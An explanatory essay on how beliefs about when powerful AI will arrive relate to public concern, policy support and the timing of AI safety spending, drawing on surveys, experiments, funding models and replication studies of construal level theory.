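# How perceived AI timelines affect concern about AI risk and support for safety work

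## What a timeline is, and how it could change concern

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a person's belief about when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People who warn about the dangers of AI often assume that others will take those dangers more seriously once they believe powerful AI is near. On this assumption, someone who expected powerful AI in 2060 but comes to expect it in 2030 would become more worried, then more supportive of regulation or safety research, and eventually governments and companies would behave differently.

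Advocates and researchers have both stated versions of this idea. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI systems, writes in *Enough about AI timelines* that a good estimate can be worth making "as a tool for outreach", and gives the example of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The same post argues that most updates to timelines shouldn't change what an advocate does. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a more explicit version. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes it as the assumption that making technological threats feel more immediate will mobilise public support for regulation or safety nets.

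The idea is plausible, but it is a series of claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is better expressed as probabilities spread over years, because hardly anyone who has thought about the matter is sure which year powerful AI will arrive. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by the end of 2040 and an 80% chance by the end of 2070, which leaves 20% for later or never. Her median arrival year, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2040, though she may consider a different year the most likely. Ben's median is also 2040, but he puts 35% on arrival by the end of 2030. A pollster who asks each of them for a single date will record the same answer, although Ben thinks arrival by 2030 is more than three times as likely as Ana does.

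"Powerful AI" also needs a definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on a very large scale, for instance by replacing most workers. Because this second definition depends on effects rather than ability, an AGI left unused under a legal ban would not qualify as transformative.

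Small changes in the definition change the forecast dates a lot. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an even odder gap from their October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates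 should be close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for set years. On the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that experts necessarily have no track record of predicting AGI.

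If professional researchers' answers double with the wording, most people probably don't have a settled probability curve in mind, and the question partly creates the belief it records. Anyone hoping to raise concern by changing timelines may therefore find these beliefs easy to shift, but the shift may also mean very little.

### From a forecast to a decision

Written out in full, the assumption has these steps:

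1. A person hears a forecast.
2. The forecast changes the date the person believes.
3. The new date makes the risk feel nearer and more concrete. (Psychologists study these feelings under the names psychological distance and construal level.)
4. The feeling of nearness raises the person's concern.
5. Concern raises support for particular policies, or moves AI up the list of issues the person cares about.
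6. Support of this kind changes what institutions do.

Each transition can fail for its own reasons. For example, a person can hear a date and reject it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that this happened with AI 2027 because people underestimate exponential growth, and so find a scenario built on it unrealistic and easy to dismiss. They infer this from general psychology, and confirming it would require testing how readers react to a date.

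Whether a shorter timeline makes someone more concerned depends on what they expect AI to do. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) grouped members of the Swedish public by attitude, and the largest group, nearly half, was mostly optimistic and only modestly concerned. To an optimist, getting advanced AI in 2030 instead of 2060 is good news, so an early date should frighten mainly those who already expect harm. Optimists can have fears too, though, since 48% of the optimistic researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

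People can also come to support a policy without becoming more worried. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it improved their opinion of the technology and did not make them feel more at risk, but it did make them more supportive of progressive social policy. So a rise in policy support after a message about AI does not prove that the message worried anyone.

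Trippenbach and colleagues draw on political science to argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutional factors largely decide the outcome, whatever people tell pollsters they favour. If they are right, majority support for AI regulation could persist for years with little effect. An official or funder who personally believes timelines are short could also act on that belief without any voter having changed their mind.

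### Concern, salience, support and action

Commentators often treat four different things as the public "taking AI risk seriously". Concern is how serious or worrying a person says a risk is. Salience is how high the issue ranks among those the person cares about. Policy support is agreement with a specific measure, such as a regulation or money for safety research. Action is what a person does, such as signing, voting, donating or passing a law.

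Many people are concerned about AI, but about different things. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, and the average was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, a little above the middle. Faked photos and audio that could sway an election worried people most, with almost 40% "extremely concerned", while fewer than 30% were very or extremely concerned about robots caring for the elderly. Faked audio already exists, so a forecast can't make it seem closer. Timelines might plausibly affect a different concern, catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, including extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI.

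These answers also differ by political party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

A large minority of American voters are intensely concerned about AI, but the issue has almost no salience for them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the early summer of 2026. 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the whole sample expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain explains this by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives,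 after which opinion can move fast. If that is correct, events will raise the issue's salience even though forecasts have not.

How low AI's salience looks depends on the poll question. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name, unprompted, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that fell under advancing computers and technology, the closest category to AI in its results. Yet *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that in October about 4 in 10 registered voters told AP-NORC pollsters that new laws on AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. About 8 in 10 said the same of the cost of living. Gallup's open question is the harder test of salience, because people can easily call one more issue a priority when a pollster suggests it.

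Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI matters more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with Gallup's result. In Gallup's July figures, the environment and abortion drew 1% each and guns less than 0.5%, so AI could rank above all three and still not be on most people's minds.

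Support for AI regulation is easier to find. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most US voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations.

Action is much rarer. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about AI, automation and jobs. Among those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The survey ended with a link to the real petition, and about 3% signed it, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

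The same experiment shows that support and action can move in opposite directions. A balanced political statement, which set out possible gains and losses from AI and promised policies for both, raised the share of participants who wanted intervention by 4 percentage points. But that statement and an optimistic one each lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. These messages were about jobs, and a warning of catastrophe might mobilise people differently. The gap between promising to sign and signing seems more likely to apply to AI safety petitions, because signing one takes just as much effort.

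### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a survey finds that people who expect AGI before 2035 worry about it more than people who expect it after 2060. This would be weak evidence for the assumption that expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more.

People may worry about AI before they form a timeline. Someone who is already anxious about AI reads more about it, follows people who share the anxiety, and picks up their forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Changing that person's timeline might not change their anxiety.

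A belief about how powerful AI can become may instead explain both answers. The smallest group in the Swedish survey was sceptical of, or indifferent to, AI's power to transform society for good or ill. A person who thinks AI is mostly hype will tend to give a late date and report little worry. Telling this person to expect an earlier date does not remove their doubt about AI's power. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, and researchers can control for it only as well as the survey measured it.

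Confounding can hide an effect of timelines on concern as well as create the appearance of one. AI enthusiasts may have short timelines and little fear, and enough of them in a sample would cancel out the people who are alarmed by the prospect of AI arriving soon. So finding no correlation doesn't rule out that short timelines raise concern.

A randomised experiment avoids this by assigning the dates people read at random. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected job-threatening "transformative AI" in one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Random assignment spreads anxious, sceptical and enthusiastic people about evenly across the groups, so any difference in their later answers larger than chance would explain must come from what they read. Shorter timelines generally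 did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies in the study, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

However, the experiment randomised only the text that participants read. Their own estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to reading a date than of how they would respond if they came to believe it.

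### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Researchers in this field often report an experiment's effect in standard deviations (SD, or d), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, and at 0.8, higher than about 79%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If the range includes zero, researchers can't rule out that there is no effect.

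In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under a future policy, and the topic felt closer to them afterwards. Compared with people who had written about something unrelated, their policy attitudes shifted by 0.67 SD on satellite cybersecurity but only 0.10 SD on science funding, a shift too small to distinguish from chance.

The interval around a forecast can be narrow even when people disagree. Grace and colleagues' interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because they surveyed more researchers, while individual predictions remained as scattered as before.

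A long causal chain should also produce small effects. If reading an early date shifts the believed date by 0.5 SD, and each later step (from believed date to felt nearness, then to concern, then to policy support) passes on half of the change it receives, policy support moves by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 SD. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were of equal size, a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.11 SD. An experiment of that size would probably detect no effect on policy support even if every step held moderately well.

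## How much an earlier arrival date should matter

Menon and Zhang's participants generally did not become more worried when they read an earlier date. Whether they should have depends on the question they were answering. An earlier date can change how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, or how urgent it is to act now. A sensible person could change their answer to one of these questions a lot without changing their answer to another.

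### Severity, likelihood and urgency

If AI kills everyone, the outcome is about equally bad in 2036 and in 2066. The date changes the severity mainly for people who discount, which means counting a harm for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 10 years away has 0.74 of its full weight (1/1.03^10), and a harm 40 years away has 0.31 (1/1.03^40). Someone who discounts at this rate and learns that the harm will come in 10 years instead of 40 should count it about 2.4 times as heavily. People who think a life lost in 2066 matters as much as one lost in 2036 should not change their view of the severity.

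A funder who doesn't discount future lives may still use a discount rate, because another disaster could come first and make work on AI pointless. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses 2% a year for this reason and gives a plausible range of 0.5% to 5%. At 2%, arrival in 10 years counts 1.8 times as much as arrival in 40. The ratio is about 1.2 at 0.5% and about 4.5 at 5%.

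How much an earlier date should matter also depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive, who will eventually die even if AI doesn't kill them. He therefore compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who agrees might welcome an early date.

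The arrival date can also change how likely people think a catastrophe is, partly because survey questions often ask about risk within a set period, and an earlier timeline makes AGI more likely to arrive within that period. Suppose a person thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 rises from 20% to 80%, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rises from 2% to 8%, even though they think AGI itself is no more dangerous than before.

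Urgency can change the most when the expected arrival date moves earlier. Suppose a research programme needs 15 years and has to finish before AGI arrives. If AGI is 40 years off, the programme can start 25 years from now, but if AGI is 10 years off, it should have started five years ago. Moving the date from 60 years off to 40, however, hardly changes what anyone should do this year, because both dates leave plenty of time.

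People who read that AI will arrive in 2030 and people who read that it will arrive in 2060 could reasonably give the same answer to a survey question about how serious human extinction would be. They should differ more on whether the government should pay for safety research this year, provided they think the research takes a long time and could work.

When a forecast gives probabilities instead of a single date, the programme has only some chance of finishing in time. Ana and Ben, the two forecasters from the previous section, both have a median of 2040, but a four-year project that starts at the end of 2026 has a 10% chance of finishing too late on Ana's timeline and a 35% chance on Ben's. Colbourn (2026), who wants a global pause on AGI development, argues that the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and puts that year at 2026.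 An early deadline makes sense for a safeguard that is useless if it comes late, but the choice of 10% depends on how much risk one accepts, and someone more cautious could choose 5%.

### Does an early date make catastrophe more likely?

The usual reason for thinking an earlier arrival date should matter is that it leaves less time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. It also assumes that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers that risk by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 40% if superintelligence arrived after 10 years and 10% if it arrived after 40. The paper calls both inputs very uncertain. The constant yearly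 reduction is also a guess, since research could slow down once people have made the easy discoveries.

The calculation includes other dangers that build up during a delay. The paper takes its figures for these from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. All natural hazards together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. Nuclear war carries about ten times that. Both are far smaller than one percentage point a year, so delay reduces the total risk unless new technologies such as synthetic biology add about a point a year.

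In *Forecasting thread*, the forecaster elifland (September 2022) asked forum readers how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived in each of several periods. Elifland's own estimates fell slowly with later arrival: 60% for 2025 to 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040 to 2060 and 45% after that. Elifland reasoned that extra time helps most if solving the problem takes hard technical work, helps less if the problem turns out to be easy, and might even hurt if the companies leading later care less about safety.

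The forecasts shown for a follow-up question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2022) fell much faster with later arrival, from 50% for 2025–2029 to 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. Moving arrival from after 2060 to the 2030s therefore multiplies the estimated risk by 1.2 in the first set of answers and by 1.9 in the second. Neither set is strong evidence about the true risk, because respondents choose to take part and nobody would be left to score their answers if the worst happened.

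These numbers also don't isolate the effect of the date. In a comment under elifland's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, explained why his risk estimates for late arrival were higher than he had expected. Because he thought AGI would come soon, he could only picture it arriving in 2042 if something strange had delayed it, such as an accident in 2025 that led to a 15-year ban, until North Korea built it anyway. By then AI would be cheaper to build and might improve faster. Someone who had always expected AGI in the 2040s would picture a calmer 2042 and could reasonably give a lower risk for the same year.

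This is the confounding problem from the previous section, but among one person's beliefs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which forecasters estimate risks under specified scenarios of AI progress, so that the estimates partly isolate the risk that fast progress adds.

An early arrival date also makes some work less valuable, because the work finishes too late to help. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, the book would keep only 20%.

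### When to spend money on safety

Cook and Corlouer's model turns a timeline into a spending decision. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, about $4 billion in 2022. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over whoever develops AI, or save. The main inputs, at their best guesses, are these:

- Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year eventually.
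- Doubling research spending speeds up the growth of research by only 23%.
- Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Influence loses half in under three years, and it costs more over time as others compete for it.
- If AGI arrived at once, it would have a 10% chance of going well.

Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well, Q, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that makes this total as large as possible:

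U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t. For each possible arrival date, the formula multiplies its probability by the chance of success given the preparations made by then, discounts the result at the 2% rate, and adds up the results. An early timeline puts more weight on the next few years, and money the funder hasn't spent when AGI arrives does no good.

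The table gives the best average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The success curve is flatter in the harder cases.

| | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

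(Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for the two cells with ranges.)

They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, so the best spending rate was higher in every case. The effect of the date depends heavily on how hard safety is. Bringing the median forward from 2040 to 2030 raises the best rate by about 40% if safety is easy, and more than quadruples it if safety is hard. This is probably because eight years is too short for a funder's money to grow until it buys a real improvement on a hard problem, whereas several decades is long enough.

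I trust the direction of this result much more than its size. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook writes that he spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each, sometimes no more. More than half of the larger pool of wealth behind the $4 billion figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes as probably its biggest weakness. One commenter on the paper thought the 2% discount rate was far too high, and a lower rate would favour slower spending. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year.

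A simpler model gives rates close to that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* finds that donors should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive this decade, then spend about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which describes the same model, finds that even an aggressive timeline doesn't push the best rate above 5%. It concludes that short timelines may call for faster spending if the model is correct, but states that the model is not correct.

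### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, argued in 2015 that AI catastrophe was too far off to work on. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it today would not be productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and "I don't know how to productively work on that". Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying he had no objection to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

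Ng grants that the problem could one day be serious, but he argues against working on it now because it is very far away and nobody can do useful work on it this early.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to worry also depends on how long a solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. Russell also thought Ng's Mars analogy was wrong. Because people are already putting huge resources into building more capable AI, he thought the situation was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

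Russell's other well-known analogy is a message from aliens. In a 2014 article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that if a superior civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not just tell it to call on arrival. The article predates Ng's remark, but it answers the view that preparation can wait when the arrival is distant.

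The asteroid and the aliens both show that a distant arrival date alone is a bad reason to wait, but both also make arrival certain, which AGI in 2015 was not. They also don't deal with Ng's second reason. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and can start designing something to deflect it, whereas safety researchers in 2015 didn't know what kind of system AGI would be. Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1% to 30% of research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. This supports Ng, though it applies less to work such as training researchers. Ord (2014) concludes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some kinds of work are worth more early and others are worth more later.

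Ng's first reason is now much weaker, because the 2047 date from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers is decades away, not centuries. Anyone who agreed with Ng because of the date should have changed their mind as forecasts shortened. Russell's argument needs no early date, since 50 years' warning is already enough reason to begin. People who accept it should become more worried by an early forecast only to the extent that it leaves less time than they think preparation needs.

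### When long timelines became short

Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that even sceptics' timelines have become short. She recalls that in 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. At the time, people with short timelines wanted to start preparing because it could come in 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within 30 and wanted to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks that was a sensible debate. But by 2025, forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged on a range of three to 20 years, and she concludes that work on technical and policy safeguards should begin immediately.

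Her conclusion follows if preparation takes long enough. With 20 years left, the 15-year programme has to start within five years, so even the sceptics have little time to spare and can agree with her without accepting the 2027 date.

Forecasts may not have converged that much. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that this was true only of people in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". Individual forecasts are also more uncertain than a range of medians suggests. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years away to 100. This weakens the claim that late arrival has become implausible. It weakens the case for starting now much less, because a 50% chance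 of arrival by 2038 is enough to make a 15-year programme urgent.

*Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that even skeptics of AI risk now often expect AGI within ten years, but still disagree with people who are worried. Its author thinks the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines". If so, persuading someone to expect AGI sooner may not change their estimate of the date they care about.

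### Plans that work whatever the date

Some advocates think the exact date hardly matters. The leader of PauseAI US argues that a good plan should still work after most changes in the forecast, and that a plan that doesn't is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. On this view, a pause on frontier development is worth demanding whether AGI is three years away or ten.

A small change in the expected arrival date of AGI should not usually change an organisation's plans. Suppose an organisation can run a campaign that produces results in two years and is worth 10 units, or build a research field that produces results in 12 years and is worth 30. Either one counts only if the results come before AGI arrives. With a 95% chance of having at least two years, the campaign has an expected value of 9.5 units. The research field is the better choice as long as the chance of having at least 12 years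 is above about 32% (9.5 divided by 30). If that chance falls from 70% to 50%, the organisation should still build the field, but if it falls to 20%, it should switch to the campaign. Most new forecasts will not push the chance below 32%, but a change of decades easily could.

Cook and Corlouer's model gives a rough idea of how much worse a funder does by ignoring AGI's arrival date. They compared their best schedules with spending 4% of the funder's money every year, whatever the date. If safety is hard and the median arrival date is 2050, the best schedule does only about 2% better. If safety is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030, it does 39% better. In their model, the result also improved by 36% when the funder had a reliable warning six months before AGI and could spend 10% of its money in that time.

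Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for concentrating on early dates even when they are unlikely: fewer people are preparing for them, and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But a later date gives money and research groups more time to grow. An established safety researcher who can start work tomorrow might therefore reasonably plan for 2030, while a student choosing a doctorate plans for 2040, even if they agree on every probability.

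## Whether distant events are thought of more abstractly

Andrew Ng had reasons for not working on a distant danger, but most people who ignore AI risk have probably never thought about it that hard. A common psychological explanation is that events decades away seem abstract, and abstract dangers don't frighten people. If so, an early forecast should raise concern by making the danger feel close and therefore concrete. The idea comes from construal level theory, which the social psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to develop in the 1990s. Menon and Zhang drew on the theory for their experiment with AI dates.

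Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support the theory. Larger and more careful experiments have since found that distance in time has very little effect on how abstractly people think, and that other kinds of distance may have no effect at all.

### From distance to abstraction to behaviour

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, distinguish four kinds:

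- **Time.** Next year is further away than tomorrow.
- **Space.** Another continent is further away than the next street.
- **Social connection.** A stranger with different interests is further away than someone much like oneself.
- **Likelihood.** An event with a 5% chance of happening is further away than one with a 95% chance.

An AI catastrophe is distant in all four ways for someone who doubts it will happen and pictures it happening in 2060, abroad and to strangers.

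The theory's central claim is that people think about distant things more abstractly. An abstract construal, or mental picture, of an event keeps its purpose and main features, while a concrete one includes the details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest may think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the same guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

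Thinking of distant events more abstractly would be useful, according to Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*. Someone planning for a time or place they know little about does better with an abstract request. For example, a request to play some music works almost anywhere, including places where a request to play a CD would fail because people don't have CDs.

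The theory also claims that abstract thinking changes judgement and behaviour. It predicts that people thinking about the purpose of an option will care more about how desirable it is and less about how easy it is. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope asked people how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns. As the campaigns became less likely to take place, people became more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the convenient ones.

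None of this implies that people worry more about an event when it is near. The theory is about how people picture an event, and either an abstract or a concrete picture could be more frightening. Someone thinking abstractly about an AI catastrophe might picture the end of humanity, while someone thinking concretely might picture a series of engineering failures at one company, which sound fixable.

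Expecting AGI soon could reduce support for an ambitious policy. The theory implies that people who think AGI is decades away will judge a treaty to halt its development mostly by whether they want one, and that people who expect AGI in 2030 will think more about how inspectors would find the data centres and whether every country would sign.

Studies of moral judgement have also not shown that people take a wrong more seriously when it is near. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was distant, and Gong and Medin reported the opposite in 2012. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (Žeželj and Jokić, 2014) then reported four larger studies, which found no systematic effect of distance in time.

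### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing ordinary activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". For each of 19 activities, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. Locking a door, for example, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The activities came from the Behavior Identification Form, a 25-item questionnaire by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner. A participant's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

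People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined tomorrow. Calderon and colleagues put the difference at 0.92 SD, a large effect. Participants also described some activities in their own words. For example, according to *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, people thinking about next year tended to describe moving into a new apartment as "starting a new life", while people thinking about tomorrow tended to describe it as "packing and moving boxes".

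The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could have been anything from small to very large. Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With two groups of 16 people, a difference normally has to reach about 0.72 SD to count as statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, every experiment of this size that found a significant effect in the expected direction would report one at least seven times too large. If a journal published only those experiments, all its published estimates would be too high.

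### The published evidence

Soderberg and colleagues combined the results of 267 experiments from 106 papers. They found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, and another on the judgements and behaviour that abstraction supposedly changes. Both effects held up across different research teams and settings. The size of the effect depended partly on how far apart the near and distant dates were.

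*Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) found that distance in time had a combined effect on abstraction of about 0.5 SD. Ledgerwood had also worked on the 2015 analysis, which she and her co-authors now thought had probably overestimated the effect because journals tend to publish positive results.

They also listed earlier experiments that used the Behavior Identification Form. Four experiments with 26 to 68 participants found effects of 0.54 to 0.88 SD, and a fifth small one found no clear effect. An experiment with 150 participants found an effect of 0.34 SD. The largest, with 897 participants, found an effect of 0.18 SD in the opposite direction, and its author never published it. One would expect roughly this pattern if chance and selective publication had produced much of the apparent effect.

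A 2024 preprint by Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2015 meta-analysis with a method that corrects for publication bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of their size should have produced, even if the effect were real.

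The corrected estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. The method averages over several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this can pull the estimate towards zero even when an effect exists. The same blog had earlier published a post called *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), so its objection doesn't come from support for the theory.

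New experiments are a better test than corrections to old ones. Sánchez and colleagues preregistered theirs, publishing their sample size, exclusions and analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the best result. To make sure participants noticed the date, they had students at the University of California, Davis, select the calendar date one day or one year ahead. The students then spent a full minute imagining their lives at that point before filling in all 25 items of the form.

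Among the 485 students left after exclusions, those who had imagined next year chose 13.9 abstract descriptions on average, and those who had imagined tomorrow chose 12.6. The difference was 0.28 SD, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.46. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but it is less than a third the size of the 1998 effect.

### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, which each tested a different kind of distance using the Behavior Identification Form.

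The time experiment repeated the 1998 study, with 2,941 participants instead of 32. The space experiment repeated a 2006 study by Fujita and colleagues, in which participants imagined having moved to an apartment nearby or in a distant city. No suitable study existed for the other two kinds of distance, so the team adapted the same designs. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and doesn't. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance of happening.

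A positive number in the table means that people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Original effect (SD) | New effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | no original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | no original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

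Only the time experiment supported the theory, and only weakly. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 for people who imagined tomorrow. The difference was also inconsistent across the 19 activities, as five clearly shifted in the predicted direction and five clearly shifted the other way.

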